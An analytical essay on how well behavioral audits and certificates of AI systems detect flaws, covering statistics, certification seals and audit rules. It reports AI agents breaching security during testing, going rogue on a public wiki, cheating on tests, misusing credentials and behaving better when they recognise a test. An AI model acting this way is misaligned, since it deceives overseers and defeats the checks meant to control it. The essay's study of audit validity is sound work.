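Any test of predictive validity needs a reliable count of incidents, and the present counts are incomplete. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January, because the search had overlooked a set of transcripts. It then scanned a broader selection of about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, lists three affected organizations. It is dated eight days before Anthropic disclosed the fourth case, so a researcher who relied on it would have undercounted the incidents.

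OpenAI's record has had similar gaps. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior. It published six reports under that framework in September (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). Four more followed in October, including two that OpenAI rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

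Studies of integrity tests have a similar problem with detected theft. A developer that searches its records carefully will report more incidents than a careless one, so its audits may appear to have missed more. Incidents also differ in severity. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases with minimal impact, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Counting each of these the same as the PyPI attack would make the total nearly meaningless.

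### Forecasts checked against actual use

The study by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI comes closest to a proper test of predictive validity. They took conversations from an existing model's users, removed the last reply, and had a new model write a replacement. An AI judge checked these simulated replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the team used the resulting rates as forecasts for the new model. After its release, they applied the same judge to real conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the procedure included an update made after the release.

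Starting from real conversations also brought the models' awareness of testing close to its level in actual use. When the real rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92 percent of comparable cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right in 54 percent.

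Yet the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation did beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed substantially, but this comparison favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always wrong for rates that changed, and nobody knows beforehand which rates those will be. The largest error was for "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its search tool as a calculator. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

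The study shows that developers can make forecasts, check them and publish the errors. It provides much less evidence about serious incidents. It excluded OpenAI's coding agent and business customers. The same AI judge also scored both sides of the comparison, so any misbehavior it could not recognize would be missing from both.

Audits can also miss rare events. Finding no cases in a sample, like getting a perfect score on planted problems, only sets a limit on the true rate. If an audit finds no cases in 100,000 conversations, it rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3 in 100,000. A system that handles a billion conversations could still produce about 30,000 cases.

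### A study that would answer the question

To find out whether audits predict incidents, researchers would need to record a score for every audited system before release and deposit it with someone who has no stake in the result. The deposit would also include the system's exact version and setup, and a forecast based on the score. The researchers would define incidents and severity levels in advance, so nobody could adjust the definitions to fit the outcome.

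After release, they would search every system's records with the same methods and for the same length of time. The people judging possible incidents should not know the audit scores. Outsiders can do some of this work. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident. The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated. Such logs could supply the outcomes for the study if they also recorded how much each system had been used, for example in hours of agent work, so that incident rates could be compared.

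The analysis would then compare incident rates between systems with good and bad scores, and check whether the scores predicted more than a simple forecast based on the previous version. Suppose both groups have the same amount of use. If the audit were worthless, four unrelated incidents would all fall in the badly scoring group one time in 16, so a few incidents would be weak evidence. If the badly scoring systems had twice the incident rate, the study would need about 70 independent incidents for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Several runs that fail in the same way, like the four that made up the Opus 4.7 incident, would not count as independent. Researchers could count more cases by including attempts that a safeguard blocked, although these might not predict real harm equally well.

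An audit could also look less accurate because developers act on its findings. If it finds a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, the predicted incident never happens and the warning looks false. If the developer cancels the release, the worst systems disappear from the sample, much as rejected applicants disappear from studies of hiring tests. The researchers would therefore have to record every fix and cancellation, audit each repaired version again, and use the new score as the forecast.

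Some of this work could start with public scores, such as the cheating rates Gray Swan has published for 20 models. Researchers could treat these rates as forecasts and check them against how often the same models cheat in use over the following year. The developers would have to give researchers access to their records.

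## How much should a passed audit reassure those who rely on it?

The probability that a system is flawed despite passing its audit depends on the audit's sensitivity *Se*, its specificity *Sp*, and the base rate *p* of the flaw among audited systems.

A share *p* of audited systems has the flaw, and the audit misses 1 − *Se* of those. A share 1 − *p* is sound, and the audit clears *Sp* of those. The probability that a system is flawed although it passed is therefore

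*p*(1 − *Se*) / [*p*(1 − *Se*) + (1 − *p*)*Sp*]

Suppose vendors audit 1,000 systems, 20 percent of which have the flaw, with a specificity of 95 percent:

| Sensitivity | Flawed systems that pass | Sound systems that pass | Chance that a passed system is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 180 | 760 | 19 percent |
| 50 percent | 100 | 760 | 12 percent |
| 90 percent | 20 | 760 | 2.6 percent |

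The chance of a flaw was 20 percent before the audit, so a pass from the least sensitive audit changes almost nothing. Specificity matters much less than sensitivity. If the audit with 50 percent sensitivity had a specificity of 80 percent instead of 95, the chance of a flaw after a pass would rise only from 12 to 14 percent. A vendor that advertises how rarely it raises false alarms therefore tells customers little about how much a pass should reassure them. If nobody has measured the sensitivity, the chance of a flaw after a pass could be anywhere from zero to about 21 percent.

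A small validation trial narrows that range only slightly. Anthropic's auditors caught all three saboteurs, which supports a sensitivity of at least 37 percent. At 37 percent, a system that passed the audit in this example would still have a 14 percent chance of being flawed.

The chance that a passed system has a flaw can also be low simply because the flaw is rare. If only 1 percent of systems have the flaw, a passed system has a 0.9 percent chance of having it, even if the audit detects only 10 percent of flawed systems. Similarly, in the example of 10,000 employees, nearly everyone who passed the polygraph was loyal because nearly all the employees were loyal to begin with.

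Customers should also ask how many audits the developer commissioned. If each audit has a sensitivity of 50 percent, a flawed system has an 87.5 percent chance of passing at least one of three independent audits. If the developer then publishes only a passing result, the chance that the system is flawed is 18 percent, but a customer who knew of only one audit would calculate 12 percent.

### No failures in 2,000 trials

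Suppose a vendor runs 2,000 trials and sees no failures. Like a perfect score on planted problems, this only sets a limit on the true rate. If the trials are independent, the 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate *q* at which *n* clean trials in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 2,000 trials, this limit is about 0.15 percent. A system that customers use ten million times could therefore fail up to 15,000 times, though the true number could be zero.

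Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a shortcut to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a particular operation. After *n* operations, they can take 3/*n* as the upper limit on the risk. The shortcut works for more than about 30 cases. The number of error-free cases needed grows quickly as the acceptable error rate falls. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that showing an error rate below one in 1,000 takes about 2,995 cases without an error. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million.

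The number of trials also limits an audit's sensitivity to rare problems. A system that misbehaves once in 1,000 uses has an 86 percent chance of doing so at least once in 2,000 trials, but only an 18 percent chance in 200. An audit of 200 trials will usually miss the misbehavior, however good its scenarios are.

All of this assumes that the auditor would notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that reports no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If an AI judge detects only half of all failures, the bound after 2,000 clean trials doubles to 0.3 percent, or 30,000 failures in ten million uses.

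The trials also have to be independent. A vendor might run 20 scenarios 100 times each. If the system always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the vendor has only 20 independent observations, and the bound is 14 percent instead of 0.15 percent. When no run fails, the results cannot show whether this has happened, because there is no variation from which to estimate the correlation. The vendor has to assume something about how failures arise. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a mathematical paper on agents that work through many steps, likewise finds that a clean record bounds an agent's risk only under an assumed model of its failures.

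Finally, the bound applies only to the kinds of cases the vendor sampled. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested AI models that turn written descriptions into a formal engineering language. All 604 cases eventually met the required standard, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5 percent, but the paper limits that claim to the mixture of prompts and models it tested.

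An audit that uses an unrepresentative sample can greatly underestimate how many failures are possible. If no trial covered 1 percent of actual use, the trials set no limit on the failure rate there. The upper bound for ten million uses therefore rises from 15,000 failures to about 115,000. An audit can also underestimate failures if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, even if the tasks are perfectly representative.

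### Narrow tests and general approval

A weak audit does harm mostly through what people do after reading the result. For example, they may mistake a narrow finding for general approval.

The best evidence comes from the privacy seals that websites began to display in the late 1990s. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave each web form a unique email address to see how much junk mail followed, and it downloaded programs and installed them on virtual computers to check for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4 percent were untrustworthy by these measures, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without one.

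TRUSTe's seal mainly concerned whether a site disclosed how it collected and used personal information. It did not limit how many emails a site could send or regulate the software a site offered. One certified company made advertising software known to install itself without consent and disguise itself as a printer driver. Edelman argues that users nevertheless took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general.

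TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study and described its own standards as strict and its process as rigorous. TRUSTe and the study could both be right, since a site can follow its privacy policy and still distribute spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and did not measure how users interpreted the seal, but the comparison shows that the seal was a poor guide to harms outside its scope. AI audits carry the same danger. In *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming*, Nonnecke (2024) warns that the way an auditor defines one risk can leave other risks unexamined.

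Surprisingly, certified sites were worse than average. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which untrustworthy sites were more likely to seek and obtain the seal. A seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones, and in this sample untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to have it. If AI developers with the most to hide were the keenest to buy certificates, flaws would likewise be more common among audited systems than among systems in general. Requiring every developer to have an audit would remove this selection bias.

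A stricter certifier, BBBOnLine, seemed to do better. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. This is weak evidence, because the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. Among sites with web forms or downloads, BBBOnLine's members did worse than others, though again not significantly. Its more careful evaluations caused a backlog. It had issued only 631 certificates and later closed the program to new applicants.

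Sites may keep paying for a worthless seal until users learn not to trust it. TRUSTe survived even as the share of sites on its membership lists that SiteAdvisor rated untrustworthy rose from zero in 1998 to 3.4 percent in January 2006. Edelman suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, and that less trustworthy sites could then benefit from it because users were slow to notice. An audit vendor whose first clients are well-known, careful developers could build a similar reputation without having a sensitive test.

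### From a detailed report to a seal

The detail in an auditor's report often doesn't reach the customer. Accountants write SOC 2 reports on a company's controls for readers who know enough about the company's services to interpret the reports. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, stresses that a SOC 2 report is not a certification, according to *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* in the Journal of Accountancy. Yet some software vendors promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, although the examinations never use that term.

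Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* quotes accountants who fear that promises of fast, easy SOC examinations are producing template reports. One says that any five reports from some providers are identical apart from the client's logo. These accountants compete with the cheaper providers, who reply that their tools make the examinations more efficient and accessible. But the AICPA took the problem seriously enough to change its own checks. In May 2026 it told peer reviewers, who inspect accounting firms, that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Reviewers who see warning signs may compare about five engagements. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm ignored each client's risks, the work does not meet professional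 standards.

The dispute over Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, concerns an extreme version of the problem. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused it of fabricating evidence and steering customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped reports, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). According to Development Corporate, the whistleblower found identical boilerplate in 99.8 percent of 494 reports. Delve denied producing the reports and said it supplied templates to independent auditors. Shared templates would explain the identical text, so the text alone does not prove fabrication, but it does suggest that a reader could not have learned much about any one company from its report.

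Experiments with AI certificates suggest that many people respond to a seal without knowing how good the test behind it is. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine applying for a job through a fictional AI system that screened candidates. In their first experiment, with 128 people, a simple "trustworthy AI" label raised the intention to use the system by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, a label that also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI increased trust further, though it gave no evidence that anyone could test for those requirements accurately.

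In a third experiment, with 846 people, seeing a labeled system reduced trust in the competence of an unlabeled one. A developer with a sound system could therefore lose customers by declining to buy a weak certificate. All three experiments measured stated intentions toward fictional products, so the effect on actual purchases could be much smaller.

Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people and also found that labels increased trust, especially when the stakes were high. But Wischnewski, Krämer et al. (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally made no difference unless people trusted the issuer. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the AI system itself, but they understood these seals the least. These studies mostly involved ordinary users, and a company's purchasing department may read certificates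 more carefully.

Fear of lawsuits could encourage auditors to simplify their audits. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, cites a suggestion that audits should stay close to a yes-or-no question if auditors could be liable for false assurance. The answer to a narrow question is easier to defend in court, but a bare "yes" leaves out the failure rate, the number of trials and the conditions tested. NTIA considers it critical to disclose an audit's scope and method.

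### Relaxed safeguards and shifted responsibility

A customer who trusts a certificate may check the system less. *Certified But Imperfect* describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the paper, certification slightly reduced people's vigilance before they used the system, from 3.87 to 3.67 on the study's scale. Once they had used it, its reliability mattered far more than the certificate, and poor performance disappointed them more when the system was certified.

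This is reassuring for systems that fail often, because users will notice the failures, but less so for the problems that behavioral audits look for. Someone whose coding agent misuses a credential once in 1,000 tasks may see months of good work first, and could relax for good reasons as well as bad ones. The experiment also measured only vigilance and did not test whether organizations remove safeguards such as human approval. The closest evidence on that comes from US agencies, some of which relaxed their precautions for new employees who had passed a polygraph.

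A certificate can also leave nobody clearly responsible for an error. TRUSTe's seal encouraged users to trust a site, but its terms prohibited them from relying on the certification. TRUSTe concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. A user harmed by a certified site would have had little help from TRUSTe.

IANS notes that if the allegations about Delve are true, companies that relied on the certifications could be legally liable. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* makes the same point and advises companies to interpret SOC 2 reports instead of just collecting them. If an audited AI system fails, the developer could point to the auditor, the auditor to the narrow scope of its report, and the customer to the certificate.

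More auditing does not necessarily solve this. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* cites the accounting scholar Michael Power's idea of a "regress of mistrust," in which the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company, and then needs someone to audit the auditor. Publishing the first auditor's measured sensitivity would give the public some evidence to check.

### When an imperfect audit is worth having

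An audit of an AI system can be useful even if it misses many problems, because any well-documented fault it finds is worth fixing. TRUSTe said that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn its seal, and that every site it certified had to change its policies, practices or website before certification. These figures come from the certifier and do not show how important the changes were, but some users probably benefited. SOC 2 examiners also describe adverse findings as a chance for a company to improve its controls.

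The prospect of an audit may also make developers more careful. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices. It also cites a case from health care in which public report cards led providers to select patients who would improve their scores. AI developers might similarly fix problems, or they might train models to do well on the test.

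An audit's records can also be useful, even if its verdict was wrong. If the auditor keeps the full transcripts, someone can search them again after an incident or score them with a better judge.

Erlei and colleagues also tested whether incomplete information helps people choose among AI systems. Participants could hand decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, to one of ten AI systems of varying quality. Some saw each system's accuracy score but not a second score that also affected its quality. These participants were much better at avoiding bad systems than those who saw neither score, though the benefit shrank when most of the systems were bad. This supports publishing partial results, but because the accuracy scores were true, it does not show that people benefit from a verdict that may be wrong.

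Whether an imperfect audit does more good than harm depends on how much people relax after a pass. Suppose developers fix or withdraw every system that the audit correctly flags, and reliance on a pass increases the expected harm from each missed flaw by a proportion *r*. The total harm, relative to having no audit, is then

(1 − *Se*)(1 + *r*)

The audit reduces harm if *r* is less than *Se* / (1 − *Se*). At a sensitivity (*Se*) of 10 percent, the limit on *r* is 11 percent. At 50 percent it is 100 percent, and at 90 percent it is 900 percent.

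For example, if customers stop reviewing an agent's work after it passes, a flawed agent might do 50 percent more damage. An audit with 10 percent sensitivity would then increase total harm by 35 percent, while one with 50 percent sensitivity would reduce it by 25 percent. Even the weaker audit would reduce total harm by about a third if it led developers to release half as many flawed systems. Nobody has measured *r* or the deterrent effect for AI audits, so these figures only illustrate what the answer depends on. They also leave out the audit's cost and the harm done by false alarms.

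A narrow scope makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose the audited flaw accounts for only half of the expected harm from a system, but customers become less careful about all of it. With a sensitivity of 50 percent, the audit then reduces total harm only if *r* is below 33 percent, instead of below 100 percent.

If nobody relaxes their precautions because of a pass, *r* is zero, and any audit that finds real faults reduces harm. A developer can therefore reasonably commission an audit of unknown sensitivity to look for faults, but has no good reason to advertise a pass. Customers who see such a pass should keep the permission limits, human approval and monitoring they would have used without it.

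## What do present rules require of AI auditors, and who pays them?

None of the main rules for AI audits requires auditors to show how often their tests detect a known problem. The European Union's rules come closest, with a general requirement for scientific rigor. The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. In one Indian state where factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors passed nearly nine out of ten factories that exceeded an air pollution limit.

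| Rules | Who may audit | Independence | Proof that the methods work | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (2026) | An external auditor or evaluator | Required but undefined | None | A committee of the company's board |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Evaluators with expertise in the risk and in testing models | No financial or managerial dependence on the developer | Rigorous methods, but no measured detection rate | The EU's AI Office |
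| California and New York laws on frontier AI | No audit required | None | None | The public learns how far outsiders took part |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Anyone impartial | No role in the tool and no financial interest | None, because the city prescribes the calculation | The public sees a summary |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Bodies that certify how a company manages AI | No consulting for clients they certify | Competent staff, but no measured accuracy | The client |
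| AIUC-1, a private standard | AIUC runs the tests, and firms it accredits review controls | AIUC sets the terms | None in its list of requirements | The client, which may share it |

### The White House accord

The accord of September 29, 2026 is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies should have for frontier models, the most capable ones:

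1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from breaking into other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether they work
4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The external auditor therefore examines the controls. It could do this by confirming that the monitoring software runs and that staff respond to its alerts, without testing how the model behaves. But in December the White House described the job as monitoring "model safety," which sounds more like a behavioral audit. A company could cite either description, and a controls review is probably easier to pass.

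According to Stan, the companies must hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by December 31, but have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum standards for those controls in place. An auditor hired at the first deadline may have no standards to audit against for a month, and the company may ask it to help write them. Desai warns that a firm that helped design the controls may not judge them objectively.

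The auditor reports to the board committee, which each company will "aim" to convene by January 31, according to The Jerusalem Post. According to Mascellino, the accord gives customers and regulators no right to see the reports. It also has no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and continues to oppose federal legislation on AI. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objected that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

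The accord could still lead to better rules. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The companies could use those meetings to agree on how to validate an audit without waiting for Congress, but they would then be setting the standard for their own examiners.

### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

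The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," broadly the most powerful models, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to document adversarial testing. The Act does not require outside evaluators, but the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls for them. Companies can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Most leading Western developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

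Companies that follow the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model for each systemic risk. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security. They must not depend on the developer financially or answer to its management. The code does not specify how large a fee would make an evaluator dependent, which matters for a small institute with few possible clients.

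Two exceptions weaken the promise of outside evaluation. A developer can skip the evaluation if it shows that its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is realistic because few evaluators have the necessary skills, but it lets the developer judge which applicants are qualified.

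The code requires more of evaluation methods than any of the American rules do. Evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and evaluators must try hard enough to bring out a model's abilities that the results do not understate them. These are the right properties to require, but an evaluator could meet all these requirements on paper by describing a careful procedure, without ever having tried it on a model with a known flaw.

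The developer sends its safety report and any available reports from outside evaluators to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risks.

The Act also provides for evaluations that the developer does not commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It may evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The developer would not choose these experts, and they would have no reason to worry about repeat business from it. But the Act sets no standard of accuracy for their tests either.

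For most of the systems that the Act calls "high-risk," including hiring software, the provider may assess its own compliance without any outside body.

### California and New York State

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure instead of audits. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by disclosing that none were.

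California's legislature went further in 2024, passing a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The audits would have assessed whether developers complied with the law, including whether they followed their own safety plans, so an audit could have been correct even if the model misbehaved.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach and takes effect in January 2027.

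One advantage of disclosure over a weak mandate is that it doesn't create a certificate that customers could mistake for proof of safety. But readers can't learn from it how good the evaluator's tests were.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has the longest experience with a compulsory algorithm audit. It has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Under the law, employers may not use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined those tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

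The city's independence rules disqualify an auditor who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, who has an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit, or who has a financial interest in either. In practice, the employer or vendor still hires and pays the auditor.

Under New York City's Local Law 144, auditors don't need evidence that their method works, because the city prescribes the calculation. They compare the tool's selection rates for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group, using ratios like those in the federal Uniform Guidelines. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144.

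Because the calculation is prescribed, two auditors with the same data should get the same answer. No one can promise that for an audit of deception or cheating. But prescribing the calculation also narrows the audit's scope. The ratio does not show whether the tool picks good workers or discriminates by age or disability, and the auditor usually depends on data that the employer or vendor supplies.

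In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider cannot distinguish an employer that ignored the law from one that had no such tool.

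In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office reviewed how well the city enforced the law. The city department responsible had found one case of noncompliance among 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department mostly relied on complaints, and it had received two in about two years. There may have been so few partly because people had trouble complaining. Operators at the city's 311 hotline sent three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the wrong place.

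The 17 cases were only "potential" violations, and some may have had an innocent explanation. But two reviewers of the same companies disagreed greatly on a question much simpler than whether an AI agent is honest. A regulator that demands behavioral audits would need to repeat some of them to find out whether anyone is following the rule.

### ISO/IEC 42006

The international standard *ISO/IEC 42001* describes how an organization should manage its use and development of AI, and private certification bodies issue certificates to organizations that comply. A newer standard, *ISO/IEC 42006*, sets requirements for those certification bodies. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, it covers conflicts of interest, liability, financing, and the technical competence of auditors.

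An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States, examines whether the certifier is competent and impartial. So one organization writes the standard, another checks the certifiers, and the certifiers check the companies.

BSI, the British standards organization, says the new standard is needed because there is a shortage of qualified auditors. Hundreds of UK firms offer AI assurance, and many of them also develop AI. BSI sells certification and would benefit from tighter rules for its competitors, but a market in which developers vouch for AI systems does need rules on independence.

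EVS's *Auditing AI management systems* explains that the new standard builds on *ISO/IEC 17021-1*, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The general standard bars certifiers from consulting for clients they certify, but those clients still pay for the audits.

An auditor working under *ISO/IEC 42006* checks whether the company assesses its risks, assigns responsibility and follows its own procedures, rather than how a particular AI system behaves. *ISO/IEC 17025* requires testing laboratories to validate methods they develop themselves, which is much closer to what a behavioral audit needs. *ISO/IEC 42006* instead follows the tradition for certifiers, which relies on the auditor's training and impartiality rather than a measured error rate.

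### AIUC-1 and the company behind it

The most prominent commercial certificate for AI agents is AIUC-1. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a startup that announced $15 million in seed funding in 2025. One of its founders was previously chief operating officer of METR, the non-profit evaluator, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025).

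AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, lists them. Many call for policies and records, such as a plan for AI failures or a list of the places where the company processes data. Others call for safeguards, such as those against an agent exceeding its authority. At least every three months, third parties must test how well the system avoids harmful output, output outside its purpose, invented facts, and unauthorized use of tools. The certificate lasts 12 months and lapses without the quarterly tests.

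AIUC-1 sets fewer requirements for an internal agent with little access to data than for one that serves customers and has access to their records, so two certificates may cover different things. In its "society" area, which includes cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, a company can either implement guardrails or document them.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes four steps to certification, which usually take four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff first look for gaps between the company's practices and the standard, and then help the company close them. AIUC next runs the technical tests, which involve "thousands of adversarial scenarios" based on real incidents, according to Schellman's (2026) press release announcing that it had become the first authorized auditor. Finally, an audit firm examines the evidence and decides whether the company conforms, and AIUC issues the certificate.

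The requirements in CompliancePoint's list apply to the company that wants the certificate. None of them requires the testers to measure what share of flawed agents would fail.

AIUC, which sells the AIUC-1 scheme, also decides which firms may audit under it. BSI carries out the "Operational Controls Audit" (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced in November that AIUC had fully accredited it. Sensiba also certifies companies under *ISO/IEC 42001*, for which it holds accreditation from ANAB, an independent body. Because Sensiba is called "accredited" for both, a buyer might not realize that its AIUC-1 accreditation isn't independent.

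Other organizations have endorsed AIUC-1. The non-profit Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which contributed to the standard, now lets certified companies show an AIUC-1 "trustmark" in its public registry. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had one of its agents certified and joined the consortium that helps shape the standard. AIUC's co-founder said this could lead to "a broader assurance relationship." An endorsement from a contributor or customer is not independent evidence that the tests work, though none of these arrangements is improper and a standard benefits from the advice of people who will use it.

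In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA announced a joint offering of SOC 2 examinations and AIUC-1 certification. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The partnership should bring experienced auditors to the work. It does less for the behavioral tests, because AIUC runs them and is not an accounting firm, so the AICPA's peer reviewers don't inspect it.

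### Critics' questions and AIUC's answer

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser raises three concerns about the scheme. First, AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent," so the company seeking certification decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. Second, that company chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. The third concern, which he considers the most serious, is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificate makes available. Another critic, Zack Korman, sees a conflict of interest at every step.

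AIUC has a further conflict of interest because it helps clients close gaps. If an agent then fails the tests, the failure reflects badly on AIUC's own work. The ISO rule against consulting for clients exists to prevent this conflict, but it doesn't apply to AIUC-1. Schellman says that it acts only as an assessor and has no conflicts of interest. That answers the concern about Schellman's part of the audit, but not about the tests, which AIUC runs.

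AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC itself will lose money if a certified agent causes a loss. There is some evidence that companies value having certification and insurance together. *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* reports that the voice AI company obtained a policy covering its agents based on their AIUC-1 certification. AIUC's chief executive told Fortune (2025) that insuring agents would become mainstream within a few years, because a product that promises to do the work creates a larger liability.

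The argument is a good one as far as it goes, and credit rating agencies had no such stake before the 2008 financial crisis. How strong the incentive is depends on some numbers. Suppose AIUC earns *f* by certifying a flawed agent that it should have failed. Let *i* be the chance that the client also buys insurance, *c* the chance that the flaw leads to a claim, *L* the size of the claim, and *s* the share of it that AIUC bears itself. Strictness pays only if

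*i* × *c* × *L* × *s* > *f*

As an invented example, let *f* be $50,000, *c* 5 percent and *L* $2 million. If every certified client buys a policy and AIUC bears the whole loss, a wrong pass has an expected cost of $100,000, which is more than *f*, so AIUC should be strict. If only a quarter of clients buy a policy, or if AIUC passes three quarters of the risk on to other insurers, the expected cost falls to $25,000, which is less than *f*, and AIUC profits from being lenient. AIUC would also lose business if it became known for bad certificates, but TRUSTe's privacy seal survived for years while the quality of its members declined.

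Insurance also covers only losses that lead to a claim. If an agent misuses a colleague's credentials and nobody finds out, AIUC pays nothing. LawAI, a research institute, describes how insurers can make their clients safer by requiring them to meet standards, monitoring them and charging careful clients less. It also describes the usual objection, moral hazard, which is that insured companies take less care because someone else will pay.

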